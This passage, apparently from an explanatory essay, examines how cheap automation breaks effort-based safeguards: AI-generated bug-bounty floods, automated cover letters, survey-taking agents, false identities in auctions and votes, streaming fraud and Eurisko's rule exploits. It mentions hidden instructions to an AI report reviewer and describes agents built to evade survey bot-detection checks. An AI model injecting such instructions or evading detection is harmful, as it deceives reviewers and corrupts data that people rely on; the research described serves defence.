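Other exchanges now offer similar bets with different protections. CME Group's hourly contracts settle on the average price over the last 30 or 60 seconds, weighted by trading volume. Nasdaq's yes-or-no options on its index of 100 large companies last at least a week and settle at the exchange's closing auction, which combines many traders' orders into one price. Kalshi added 15-minute contracts on gold and silver in August 2026. The record of 15-minute Bitcoin contracts is encouraging, but the most lopsided windows of the five-minute Bitcoin contract fell disproportionately at night and at weekends, when it takes less money to move the price. A 15-minute contract may therefore be less safe for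 a thinly traded asset.

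## Cost of effort: bug bounties, job applications and paid surveys

Many schemes that anyone can enter for free rely on the fact that entering takes time, so people mostly enter when they think they have a decent chance. Few people would compare thousands of contracts for a profit of a few cents each. Until recently, few would have written a hundred job applications in an evening or reported a hundred suspected faults to a software company.

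In a bug bounty, a company promises a reward to any outsider who finds a security flaw in its software and reports it privately. Someone at the company has to read each report and check whether the flaw is real.

### The unstated entry fee

Suppose a real flaw earns a reward B of $1,000, and the time and effort of sending a report are worth c dollars to the sender. If p is the chance that the flaw is real, sending the report is worthwhile when pB > c, or p > c/B.

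If a bug bounty pays $1,000 and a report takes $500 worth of somebody's time, the report is worth sending only when its chance of earning the bounty is above 0.5. A program that can produce a report for $1 profits on average from sending any report with a chance above 0.001.

The company's costs don't fall in the same way. If a review costs $100 and p is the probability that a report describes a real flaw, the company spends $100/p on reviews for each real flaw it finds. That is $200 when p is 0.5 and $10,000 when p is 0.01. Someone who sends 1,000 reports with p at 0.01 spends $1,000 and can expect $10,000 in rewards for ten real flaws, while the company spends $100,000 on reviews.

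When reports are cheap, senders also have less reason to check them. At $1 a report, finding out that a flaw is imaginary saves the sender only $1, so any check that costs more is a waste of money. Casey Ellis, who helped build the bounty platform Bugcrowd, says in *Needle problem?* (2026) that people have always sent the platform spam in the hope of a payout, but can now do it on a far larger scale.

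### A deposit in place of effort

The company could ask for a refundable deposit D and keep it if the flaw turns out not to be real. Sending a report then pays when

pB − (1 − p)D > c, or p > (c + D)/(B + D).

When a report costs $1, the company can bring the threshold back to 0.5 only with a deposit D about as large as the reward, since (1 + D)/(1,000 + D) = 0.5 gives D = $998.

For someone with a real flaw, a refundable deposit is better than the old arrangement, which took a day's work they couldn't get back. But it shuts out people who can't spare $1,000 while the company decides, such as students and researchers in poorer countries. Someone with ten flaws to report would need $10,000. People would also have to trust the company, which would save the $1,000 reward and keep the $998 deposit if it wrongly rejected a real flaw. The rules would have to cover duplicates too, because when several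 people run similar tools on the same code, someone can be second to report a real flaw without having done anything wrong.

A smaller deposit of $100, the cost of one review, might suit the company better. The threshold is then 101/1,100, or about 0.09. If the company receives ten reports, each with a one-in-ten chance of being valid, it spends $1,000 on reviews and keeps about $900 in deposits. Senders also have a reason to check their own reports, because each false one they hold back saves them $101.

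In May 2025, Willison (2025) reproduced a post in which the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, announced an instant ban for anyone who sent "AI slop" and said the project would charge senders for the wasted time if it could. The project has since ended its paid bounty, according to Splunk. The larger companies have mostly responded with freezes, caps and filters, so the case for deposits still rests on arithmetic like the above.

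### What happened to bounties in 2026

HackerOne runs bug bounty schemes for other companies. According to the company's own account, Lee's *Navigating the AI Wave*, the number of reports more than doubled in February 2026, when more advanced AI models came out. Public schemes were affected more than private ones, and schemes that cover open-source software were affected most, because anyone can run a scanner on public code. The software company Elastic, a HackerOne customer, received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, according to its *Agents vs. agents*.

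Google's bounty for its open-source software offered between $100 and $31,337 when it opened (Paganini, 2022, *A new Google bug bounty program now covers Open Source projects*). Google later asked for better evidence, requiring senders for some projects to reproduce the flaw in its testing system or supply a correction that the project had accepted (Briefly, *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*). On 1 October 2026 it stopped accepting reports of flaws in the products themselves, blaming a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 and meanwhile directs researchers to its other schemes, including one that pays for improvements to the code.

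Apple limited how many reports a researcher can have open at once and added cooldown periods, according to a Financial Times story that Leong (2026) summarises in *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*. Many of the reports that led to the cap convincingly described flaws that did not exist or were purely theoretical.

Microsoft has given the most detailed figures, which Ellis reports from a conference talk by Joe Miller about running the company's queue. Submissions rose tenfold to about 10,000 a month. The share with nothing to fix peaked at 42% and has since fallen to 24%. An engineer needs at least an hour to establish that a reported flaw doesn't exist, so at 24% these reports take 2,400 hours a month, the work of roughly 15 full-time engineers. At the old volume of about 1,000 reports a month, even a 42% share would have taken 420 hours.

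### Real flaws have multiplied too

In May 2025, curl's maintainer had yet to see a valid security report made with AI help. Valid AI-assisted reports are now common. The AI tool XBOW reached the top of HackerOne's American leaderboard with 285 vulnerabilities, according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads the work, credits its success to a final step in which conventional software, not a language model, confirms each flaw. Project Glasswing, which uses Anthropic's models to search for flaws in other organisations' software, had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

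Ellis roughly estimates that both real and false reports have increased about tenfold. Suppose a company used to receive 20 real reports and 80 false ones a month, and now receives 200 and 800. At $100 a review, each real flaw still costs $500 to find, but the monthly bill has risen from $10,000 to $100,000. A well-chosen deposit could remove most of the 800 false reports. The company would still have ten times as many real flaws to confirm and repair, a problem caused by a shortage of engineers rather than poor incentives.

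The share of valid reports also varies widely between companies. Most of the automated reports to Google's scheme were invalid, while about three-quarters of the reports to Microsoft now contain something to fix. The low threshold in the model is the quality of the worst report worth sending, and many senders have much better ones.

### Caps, reputation and automated review

Capping the number of reports a researcher can have open discourages weak reports without charging a fee. With a cap of five, a doubtful report takes the place of a better one, so someone with 1,000 candidates will send the five most promising. The cap doesn't stop 1,000 people from each sending one bad report, and a sender can get around it by opening more accounts.

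It can also stop good reports, which is the best-documented effect of Apple's cap. Leong reports that Bynario, an Italian security company, used an OpenAI model to find more than 50 potential flaws in macOS in three weeks. One of them could let an attacker take full control of a Mac, and might have sold for $100,000 to $200,000 on the black market. Apple's system refused the report because Bynario had reached its limit. Bynario has an interest in publicising its tool, but any productive researcher would run into the same problem, especially if Apple is slow to close old reports. Ticong (2026), in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*, also notes concern about delays to credible reports.

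A researcher who has built up a good reputation over time risks losing it by sending a false report, while a new account has nothing to lose. HackerOne uses its records to tell experienced researchers from new accounts that rely entirely on automated tools, and sends their reports to different analysts. Lee says this has brought meaningful improvements but gives no figures. HackerOne also uses the data to look for promising newcomers, who would otherwise have trouble getting started.

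Ellis accepts temporary limits on AI-assisted reports or on lesser-known researchers, but opposes permanent ones. A flaw is a risk no matter who finds it, and researchers whom a company turns away may stop reporting the flaws they find.

Automated review has the most evidence behind it. Elastic's engineers used to spend 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report. Its new system, which costs about $2 a report, uses one AI agent to assess the report and another to challenge the assessment. If the flaw looks plausible, the system tries to reproduce the flaw on an isolated machine. In the bounty example, replacing a $100 review with a $2 one would cut the cost of finding each real flaw from $10,000 to $200 when p is 0.01, the same as the cost with human review when p is 0.5.

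In practice the saving is smaller, because an engineer still makes the final decision on every report. Elastic compared the system's decisions with its engineers' past decisions on 764 reports, and they matched 85% of the time. That figure treats both kinds of error alike, although, as Ellis points out, wrongly accepting a report wastes an hour while wrongly rejecting one leaves the flaw in place. Agreement is also easier when most reports are bad. The system rejects about 70% of reports, so a program that rejected everything would often agree with the engineers too. In an earlier test on 300 reports, engineers had accepted only 68% of those that the system accepted.

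These results come from old reports, and Elastic, which sells the software that runs the system, has not yet published detailed results on new ones. Much of the accuracy also came from rules specific to Elastic's products. For example, some of these products are supposed to fetch data from other servers, which a general-purpose model tends to wrongly flag as a flaw. A sender can also hide instructions to the AI in the text of a report. Elastic's main protection is that the agents can't make payments, send replies or close reports by themselves.

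Requiring proof that a machine can check would shift much of the checking from the reviewer to the sender. If a report comes with a test that reliably makes the software fail, a reviewer can run it in minutes. XBOW's success suggests that AI tools can meet this standard for many flaws. But some real flaws are hard to demonstrate automatically, and Google's experience shows that applying such a requirement to only some projects may not be enough.

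### Cover letters that used to show ability

A flood of job applications makes it harder for an employer to choose, as Shahidi and colleagues expected. Automation also makes it harder to judge each applicant. A security engineer can establish in an hour whether a reported flaw is real, but an employer may not know how good a worker is until the job is finished. Employers therefore have to look for signs beforehand, and the effort behind an application used to be one.

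Suppose a letter tailored to the job raises a programmer's chance of winning a $200 contract by 20 percentage points, which is worth $40. A good programmer quickly sees what the job needs and can write the letter in $20 worth of time. A weaker one would need $60 worth. Only the good programmer writes it, so the employer can treat a tailored letter as a sign of ability even if nothing in it is useful. Economists call this signalling, after a 1973 model by Michael Spence. If software writes the letter for free, both programmers send one and the employer can't use it to tell them apart.

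Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found this pattern on Freelancer.com, where workers compete for small coding jobs by sending a price and a short written proposal. They used a language model to rate how well each proposal fitted the job, and click records to measure how long the worker had spent on the proposal. Before language models were widely used, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored helped a worker as much as lowering the price by $26, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Workers who put in more effort sent more tailored proposals and were more likely to complete the job.

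After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailored proposals fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. The platform introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023. Among proposals written with it, the more tailored ones tended to take less effort.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert modelled the market as it was before language models, then removed the signal. In this simulation, able workers could no longer show their ability, and they bore most of the harm. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, partly because better workers tend to charge more and so lose out when employers can compare only prices. Employers gained slightly, because they saved more on wages than they lost by hiring weaker workers.

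The 19% and 14% figures come from a simulation, which assumes that proposals no longer provide any information and that employers don't replace them. Real employers could use a short test or an interview instead. The model also infers each worker's ability from their bid and the time they spent on the proposal. The figures are therefore closer to a worst case for one platform than to a forecast for hiring in general. The change in what employers would pay for is firmer evidence, because it comes from their actual choices.

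Reputation was a poor substitute, because what employers could see about a worker, including the worker's record on the platform, accounted for only about 3% of the estimated variation in ability. Reputation may be more useful on a bounty platform, which records how many of a researcher's past reports were real.

### Paid surveys and attention checks

Researchers and polling companies pay people small sums, often about a dollar, to fill in online questionnaires. Some participants save effort by clicking through without reading. Attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer, are meant to catch them. Attentive people pass these checks with almost no extra work, but so do programs that read every word.

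For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a language model agent to test the attention checks used in online surveys. One part of the agent read the web page and entered the answers, with realistic reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. The other part chose the answers, using an invented person's age, education, income and politics and a record of its earlier answers. In 6,000 trials (20 attention checks, each repeated 300 times), the agent made 10 mistakes.

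Researchers also use questions that are easy for a language model and hard for most people, such as a request to recite the US Constitution. The agent declined to attempt 97.7% of these questions. When given the persona of someone who had not finished high school, it named 30% of state capitals correctly, compared with 95.5% for a persona with a postgraduate degree.

Westwood also calculated that adding between 10 and 52 false responses from such agents would have changed which candidate was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 American presidential campaign. The polls averaged about 1,600 respondents. The races were very close, so a small number was likely to be enough. An attacker would also need accounts with the polling company and would have to be chosen for the sample.

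Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing a questionnaire is much easier than going undetected on a real survey platform, which also tracks devices, account histories and unusual patterns across surveys. They add that nobody else can repeat the test because Westwood withheld the code. They also want to distinguish agents that take whole surveys from people who use a chatbot to help with an answer. One author works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's article rejected their reply. But the objection is sound, and Westwood concedes that nobody knows how many survey-taking agents are in use.

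In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common AI agents are in online surveys. Fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies looked automated, compared with about 16% of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). The suspicious responses were poor, which suggests they came from old-fashioned scripts rather than language models. Prolific funded the study and supplied its detector, which outside researchers cannot examine.

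Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) ran a more open test in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection methods on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that rarely flagged a real person but often caught an agent. On seven platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one of the five ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% of the people tested in person. Some of those who failed online will be people who pasted in text or looked up answers, so these figures are not counts of agents. Both studies found by far the worst results on Mechanical Turk.

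The tests caught every agent built by experts who had not seen them. Another designer, who knew the tests and could practise on them, built an agent that passed all four it tried to evade. That agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1. Nobody would use it to earn money at that price, but the cost would matter much less to someone who wanted to change a poll, since the 52 responses in Westwood's calculation would cost $324.

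Simpler agents are already cheap to run. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tested nine of them on a survey that had paid people £0.75. Three ran on the researchers' own computer and cost only electricity after setup. The others cost between 4 cents and $1.81 per survey. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught all nine. Free-text answers were the clearest sign that a respondent was not a person.

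Imperfect checks alone do not stop cheap agents. Suppose a survey pays $1, an agent can complete it for 4 cents, and the checks catch the agent nine times out of ten. The agent still earns an average of 10 cents per attempt, for a profit of 6 cents. If the platform also closes the account each time it catches the agent, and a new account costs more than about 7 cents, the profit disappears. An account can therefore serve as a deposit, and requiring one excludes far fewer honest people than demanding $1,000. Zhang and colleagues found that the platforms with low failure rates had sign-up procedures that seem to prevent anyone from launching many agents at once.

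## One person, one identity: agents that take part under many names

The threat of losing an account can deter misconduct only if opening another takes money or effort. Many websites require only an email address, so a program can open thousands of accounts. A rule meant to give something to each person then gives it to each account.

Suppose 60 members of an online club vote for one plan and 40 for another. One of the 40 can reverse the result by voting under 21 extra names. Per-person limits on tickets or bug reports fail in the same way. If a shop gives every new customer $10, somebody with 500 names can collect $5,000.

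When the rule divides a fixed fund, the other participants bear the loss. If 100 people share $10,000 equally, each gets $100. If one of them adds 100 names, that person gets $5,050 and everyone else gets $50. Whoever runs the fund pays out $10,000 either way, so they have less reason to look for the extra names.

### Telling strangers apart

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, asked how a computer on a network can tell whether two unfamiliar identities belong to the same participant when no central authority vouches for them. The computer can only set a task that one participant could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once.

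If a network requires a newcomer to solve a puzzle for each name, and each puzzle takes an ordinary laptop a minute, someone with the computing power of 1,000 laptops can pass as 1,000 people. If the network doesn't set all the puzzles at the same time, one laptop can solve them in turn and collect 1,440 names a day. Members could vouch for newcomers instead, but a large enough group of dishonest members can vouch for any number of invented people.

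Douceur concluded that a network without a central authority can keep out false names only under these conditions:

- All participants have nearly the same resources.
- All participants test all the names at the same time.
- A newcomer needs more vouchers than there are dishonest participants in the whole system.

No large open network can realistically meet them. Some networks implicitly rely on an authority, for example by treating each internet address as one participant, which works only while addresses are hard to get.

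### Two market stalls and a false name

False names can also defeat a strategy-proof auction. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction extends the second-price auction to several items. Bidders state what each combination of items is worth to them, and the auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total value. Each winner pays the amount by which their presence reduces the value the other bidders get.

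Suppose two adjoining market stalls are for sale. Ana values the pair at $10 but has no use for a single stall. Ben values each stall at $4, or $8 for both. If both bid truthfully, Ana wins the pair and pays $8, the value Ben would have gained without her. Under one name, Ben can win only by claiming the pair is worth more than $10 to him, and he would then pay $10 for stalls he values at $8. A bid affects what the bidder wins but not the price they pay for it, so nobody gains by lying.

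But suppose Ben enters as two people, Bill and Bob, who each bid $9 for a different stall. Their bids total $18, so they beat Ana. Without Bill, the auctioneer would have given the pair to Ana, for a value of $10. With Bill, the only other winner is Bob, who gets a value of $9. Bill therefore pays $10 − $9 = $1, and by the same calculation so does Bob. Ben gets both stalls for $2, and the seller loses $6.

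Each false bid lowers the price the other name pays. If Bill and Bob had each bid $10, Ben would have paid nothing. But with two bids of $9, Ben loses money whenever Ana bids between $13 and $18, so he needs a rough idea of her bid. A program with records of past auctions might have one.

*Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) describes a variant in which a bidder uses one false name to bid high, only to lower the price for another name, and then drops the false name without paying. Ucom, which abandoned bids for Australian television licences, also relied on being able to withdraw.

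### What a safe rule gives up

A rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by using extra names or by misreporting what they want. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, proved that no false-name-proof auction for combinations of items can always be efficient, that is, give the items to the people who value them most.

To see why, suppose an auction for the same stalls had both properties. Ana values the pair at $10, while Cleo and Dan each value a different stall at $9. An efficient auction gives Cleo and Dan one each. Cleo would still have won if her stall had been worth only $1.01 to her, and the auction could not then have charged her more than that. It can't charge her more when her value is $9 either, or she would claim it was $1.01. The same goes for Dan.

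A bidder who values each stall at $9 could enter as both Cleo and Dan and pay at most $2.02. A false-name-proof auction therefore can't charge that bidder more than $2.02 under one name. But then Ben can claim to value each stall at $9 and get both for at most $2.02, although they are worth only $8 to him and $10 to Ana. So the auction can't have both properties.

A simple false-name-proof auction sells everything as one lot under the second-price rule. Extra names can only raise the price. With Ana, Cleo and Dan, this auction gives both stalls to Ana, for a total value of $10 instead of $18. Better versions exist, but Conitzer and Yokoo cite a proof that, under certain conditions, even these do not do much better in the worst case.

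Yokoo and colleagues also found cases in which the VCG auction is safe, such as when the items are identical and each extra item is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. But sellers often let bidders bid on combinations because some, like Ana, need several items together.

Guarding against false names weakens voting even more. Conitzer and Yokoo explain that with two options, the best false-name-proof rule is essentially to adopt an option if everyone votes for it and otherwise toss a coin. If 100 people want one plan and one person wants the other, each plan has a 50% chance of being chosen.

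### Losing on purpose

Extra participants can help win a contest even if they score badly themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod organised two tournaments in which programs played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against one another, and the program with the highest total score won. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, won both. Organisers recreated the tournament in 2004 and invited researchers to enter more than one program. A team from the University of Southampton submitted 112 of the 223 entries, in four groups of 28.

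Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, explain that their programs could not send messages, so each opened with a fixed sequence of moves that the others could recognise. When an ordinary member met its group's leader, it cooperated while the leader defected, which gave the leader 5 points a round. Ordinary members always defected against outsiders to keep the outsiders' scores down.

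Southampton's programs took the first three places in the standard league. *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Slany and Kienreich of a rival team, reports that the winner scored 117,057 points and the best program from outside Southampton's team scored 100,611.

The tournament was scored on the assumption that every program was trying to score well for itself, so that a high total was evidence of a good strategy. Southampton's winning leader played tit-for-tat against programs outside its group. When Rogers and colleagues tested a group against 18 other programs, an ordinary tit-for-tat program averaged 2.10 points a round, while a leader that used the same strategy but had four helpers averaged 2.57.

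In 2005 the organisers allowed only 20 programs per institution. Southampton still won, by 5%, the league in which moves sometimes went wrong at random. Another proposed fix was to repeat the tournament and each time remove the program with the lowest total so far, which should eliminate the helpers. But when moves go wrong at random, helpers score well by cooperating with one another, so outsiders tend to be removed first. In tests of this format, groups of three or more won every time.

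Slany and Kienreich had also entered programs in 2004 under the name of an invented person, apparently without the organisers noticing. They pointed out that real people would have worked just as well, since Slany taught 750 students a year who could in theory have entered programs for the team.

### Cryptocurrency giveaways

New cryptocurrency projects often give free tokens to early users, partly to spread ownership. They identify users only by their wallets, and a program can create as many wallets as its owner wants. Using many wallets to collect extra tokens is called farming.

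Suppose a project divides tokens worth $2 million equally among all wallets that made at least five trades. Nine thousand people qualify with one wallet each. A farmer's program makes five small trades from each of 1,000 more wallets, paying $3 in fees per wallet. Every wallet gets $200, so the farmer spends $3,000 and collects $200,000. Without the farmer's wallets, the other users would have received $222 each.

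The project could instead pay in proportion to the money in each wallet on a given day. Splitting $10,000 between 100 wallets would then gain nothing, but most of the tokens would go to the richest users. Paying in proportion to the square root of the amount is a compromise, but it makes splitting profitable again. One wallet with $10,000 would have a weight of 100, while 100 wallets with $100 each would have a total weight of 1,000. Any formula that pays small participants more per dollar rewards large participants for splitting their money between wallets.

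### Listeners who did not exist

Music streaming services set aside a share of their revenue for royalties and divide it roughly in proportion to how often people play each song. False plays therefore take money mainly from other musicians. From 2017 to 2024, Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, used automated accounts to play songs he owned.

The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), quotes an estimate that Smith emailed to himself in October 2017. He had 1,040 accounts, and each could play about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440. At half a cent per play, that came to $3,307 a day, or $1.2 million a year. At times he had as many as 10,000 accounts. WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) reports that they played artificial tracks 80.9 million times in one month of 2023, about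 four times the rate he had estimated.

Smith also needed fake musicians. Too many plays of one song would have alerted the streaming services, so he spread the plays across hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs, under artist names such as "Calm Baseball" and "Calorie Event".

Charging for accounts did not stop Smith because, by his own estimate, each one brought in about $95 a month, far more than a subscription costs. He bought family plans to save money and paid for the accounts with debit cards under false names, which he loaded with $1.3 million of the proceeds. A sign-up test designed to block programs would not have stopped him either, because he paid people to fill in the forms. In 2018, a distributor told him that several services had reported streaming abuse, but he denied it and carried on. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, which distributes some of the royalties, played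 a key role in identifying the scheme, according to Music Business Worldwide.

Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026, and on 6 October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years (Cooke, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, 2026). Smith agreed to return $8 million, although the indictment had put the proceeds at more than $10 million. His lawyers argued that the scheme had little effect on other musicians. The total loss was large, but it was spread over so many people that few would have noticed their share.

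A service could make such accounts unprofitable by dividing each subscriber's fee only among the songs that subscriber plays. A false account could then never earn more than its own fee. The change would also move money between honest musicians, because those favoured by people who listen all day would earn less per play.

### Stakes

An organiser can require a deposit for each name. A refundable deposit costs very little. At 5% interest, tying up $100 for a month costs 42 cents, which would not deter the farmer who makes $197 per wallet. For deposits to work as a deterrent, the organiser has to detect false names and keep their deposits. It also has to hold all the deposits at the same time, or the same $100 can back one name after another.

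Ethereum requires deposits for validators, which makes influence over the network depend on money instead of the number of names. One owner can still run many validators. Deposits therefore don't help an organiser who wants each person to count equally.

Conitzer and Yokoo show that even a small cost per name can protect a vote between two options. In their rule, a tie gives each option a 50% chance, and each vote an option leads by adds one percentage point to its chance, so a lead of 50 wins outright. An extra name raises the chance of the voter's preferred option by at most one percentage point, so nobody buys one if it costs more than that increase is worth to them. In a large electorate, leads of less than 50 should be rare, so the majority's choice nearly always wins. But the cost has to deter the voter with the most at stake, and one percentage point is worth $10,000 to someone who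 would gain $1 million from the result.

### Identity checks

A trusted authority that gives each person exactly one identity could stop false names altogether. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that in practice this requires manual or in-person checks, which are slow and expensive in a large system. The authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities, and many people won't give a website the information needed for the checks.

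Organisers can settle a vote without checking every name. If a vote ends 100 to 60, verifying 61 names on the winning side is enough. Someone using several names can verify only one of them. The organiser deletes names whose users don't respond and recounts, repeating this until the winning side has more verified names than the losing side has names in total.

A social network can also use its record of who knows whom to find fake accounts. People seldom accept requests from strangers, so a group of accounts connected to the rest of the network through only one account is suspicious. Excluding such groups also excludes some genuine users with few connections.

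### Proof of personhood

A personhood credential lets its holder prove digitally that they are a real person without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government office, checks the applicant once and confirms that they don't already have a credential. The holder's device can then prove to a website that it has a valid credential. In a typical design, the device also gives each website a different code for the holder, which never changes. A website can therefore recognise a second sign-up by the same person, but two websites can't compare codes to find out what that person does on the other site.

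The issuer is still a central authority of the kind Douceur thought necessary, so the system is only as reliable as the issuer's checks. If a website accepts credentials from five issuers that don't compare records, one person can have five names. Privacy also prevents a website that catches someone cheating from warning other websites.

A real person can also lend their credential to somebody else's agent. Suppose the cryptocurrency project requires a credential for each wallet, and the farmer offers $50 to anyone who will lend theirs. People who have never heard of the project can earn $50 for a few minutes' work. Borrowing a thousand credentials costs the farmer $50,000, which leaves a profit of $147,000 after fees. The requirement raises the farmer's cost per name from $3 to $53, which is enough to protect a $10 sign-up reward but not a $200 giveaway.

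Lending a credential is pointless if the borrower can't use the prize, such as a visa appointment at a consulate that checks passports at the door. Tokens and money lack this protection. Online votes are also at risk. Someone who pays for a vote in a polling booth can't see whether the voter keeps the bargain, but online, an agent with a borrowed credential can cast the vote itself.

Linking the credential to something people would never hand over, such as access to their bank account, would discourage lending but make theft far more damaging. A face scan at every sign-up would not help much, because the lender could do the scan and then let the agent take over.

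Banning agents would also affect people who honestly use one to fill in their own forms. To a website, 1,000 people who each use an agent may look the same as one operator with 1,000 borrowed credentials. The website could look for accounts that act together, but Slany and Kienreich argue that no general test can always tell whether programs are colluding.

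## Finding strategies the rule-makers did not foresee

Using a hundred false names helps only a participant who has noticed that the rules reward it. Researchers who study voting hoped to guard against such strategies by deliberately making them hard to find.

### Votes that are hard to manipulate

Suppose a club is choosing between plans A, B and C. Each member votes for one plan, and ties go to A, the oldest plan. Before Dana votes, A and B have 40 votes each and C has 5. Dana likes C best and A least. If she votes for C, A wins the tie, but if she votes for B, B wins by 41 to 40. She therefore does better by misreporting what she wants.

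In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that changing the voting rule cannot remove this problem. With three or more options, every rule sometimes rewards a dishonest vote, unless one voter always decides the result alone. (The theorem assumes that every option can win and that the rule leaves nothing to chance.)

In 1989 Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proposed a way around the theorem. If finding a false vote that helps them takes too much computation, voters may as well be honest. *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?* (Walsh, 2010) describes later proofs that many voting rules are NP-hard to manipulate, meaning that no known method is always fast, as with arbitrage among many linked bets. One such rule is the single transferable vote, which Australia uses for its House of Representatives. Voters rank the candidates. The candidate with the fewest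 first places drops out and those ballots pass to their next choice, and this repeats until somebody has a majority. Changing one ballot can change who drops out first, which can change every later round.

Proofs that a voting rule is hard to manipulate concern the hardest cases, and an election needs many candidates to be one of them. For a single voter who knows how the others will vote, the method Walsh used needs at most roughly 1.62^m steps, where m is the number of candidates. A laptop can quickly do the roughly 125 steps needed for 10 candidates or the 15,500 needed for 20. Walsh also ran many millions of test elections, using random votes, correlated votes and real voting records. Almost all were easy to manipulate or easy to prove safe from manipulation.

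Conitzer and Sandholm found in *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates* that manipulation can stay hard with only three candidates when several voters with unequal numbers of votes work together. Say shareholders rank Pia, Al and Bo, and each vote gives two points to the first choice and one to the second. Al and Bo already have 195 points each, and Pia has none. Her four supporters hold 18, 30, 36 and 48 votes. If they all rank her first, she gets 264 points, but they must also give out 132 second-place points, and 69 of those would be enough for Al or Bo to tie with her. The supporters have to split these points evenly, so those with 18 and 48 votes put Al second and the other two put Bo second.

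There are more than 500 trillion ways to split 50 supporters into two groups, and finding a split that divides their votes equally is NP-hard in general. But if each supporter holds at most 1,000 votes, a standard method that keeps track of which totals are reachable needs only about 2.5 million steps. The problem becomes difficult only when there are many supporters and the numbers of votes they hold are enormous. Under this points system, the group can also easily check whether it can stop a particular candidate from winning, by ranking that candidate last and trying each rival in first place.

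Voters' ignorance of how others will vote probably protects elections from manipulation better than the difficulty of computing a manipulation does. In a large election, one voter is also unlikely to change the result. Programs weaken both protections. Conitzer and Sandholm warned in 2002 that once an expert has designed a voting program, large numbers of agents can use copies of it, including agents that represent unsophisticated voters. If 500 members of a club use the same program, whoever runs it knows 500 of the votes and can change them together. Conitzer, Lang and Sandholm add in *How many candidates are needed to make elections hard to manipulate?* that voters represented by software are likely to be more anonymous and so less scrupulous, since no neighbour will see them vote against their known opinions.

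### Eurisko's fleets

In 1981 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat won a naval war game with the help of Eurisko, a program he had written. Eurisko used rules of thumb, including some for changing its other rules. The game, Trillion Credit Squadron, was part of the science fiction series Traveller. Each player designed a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits and fought the other players' fleets.

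Conventional fleets relied on big ships, such as dreadnoughts of 75,000 tonnes. In *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, collins355 lists 96 ships in Lenat's fleet, 75 of them slow, heavily armoured missile ships of 11,100 tons, built out of small planetoids. Under the rules, armoured rock and missiles were better value than the rule-makers had realised. Later players have also pointed out that each battle was separate, so a fleet was not penalised for being too slow or too short of fuel for a long campaign.

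*Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982) set out draft rule changes after "Rocks" with nuclear missiles, rather than the expected "Star Destroyers", had won the year's tournaments. Some games had lasted more than 400 turns without a result. Lenat returned in 1982 with a fleet that was again numerous, but fast and unarmoured, and won again. As players retell it, the program had also found that a fleet could avoid being slowed down by destroying its own damaged ships. Accounts of the rule changes differ. Pete, a player who has tried to reconstruct the tournaments, guesses that special rules probably applied in 1982 but not in 1981, while *Hobby Pages* (2025), a blog about such games, suggests that the organisers raised the permitted level of technology each year. In 1983 the organisers asked Lenat not to take part.

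Lenat sifted Eurisko's suggestions and gave himself about 60% of the credit. The runner-up in 1981 had also brought many small armoured ships and, according to *Hobby Pages*, would have beaten all the conventional fleets. The second victory is more impressive, because a player who had merely stumbled on one good design would have lost the advantage when the rules changed. The organisers eventually kept Lenat out instead of finding rules that Eurisko could not exploit.

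### How trial and error finds a loophole

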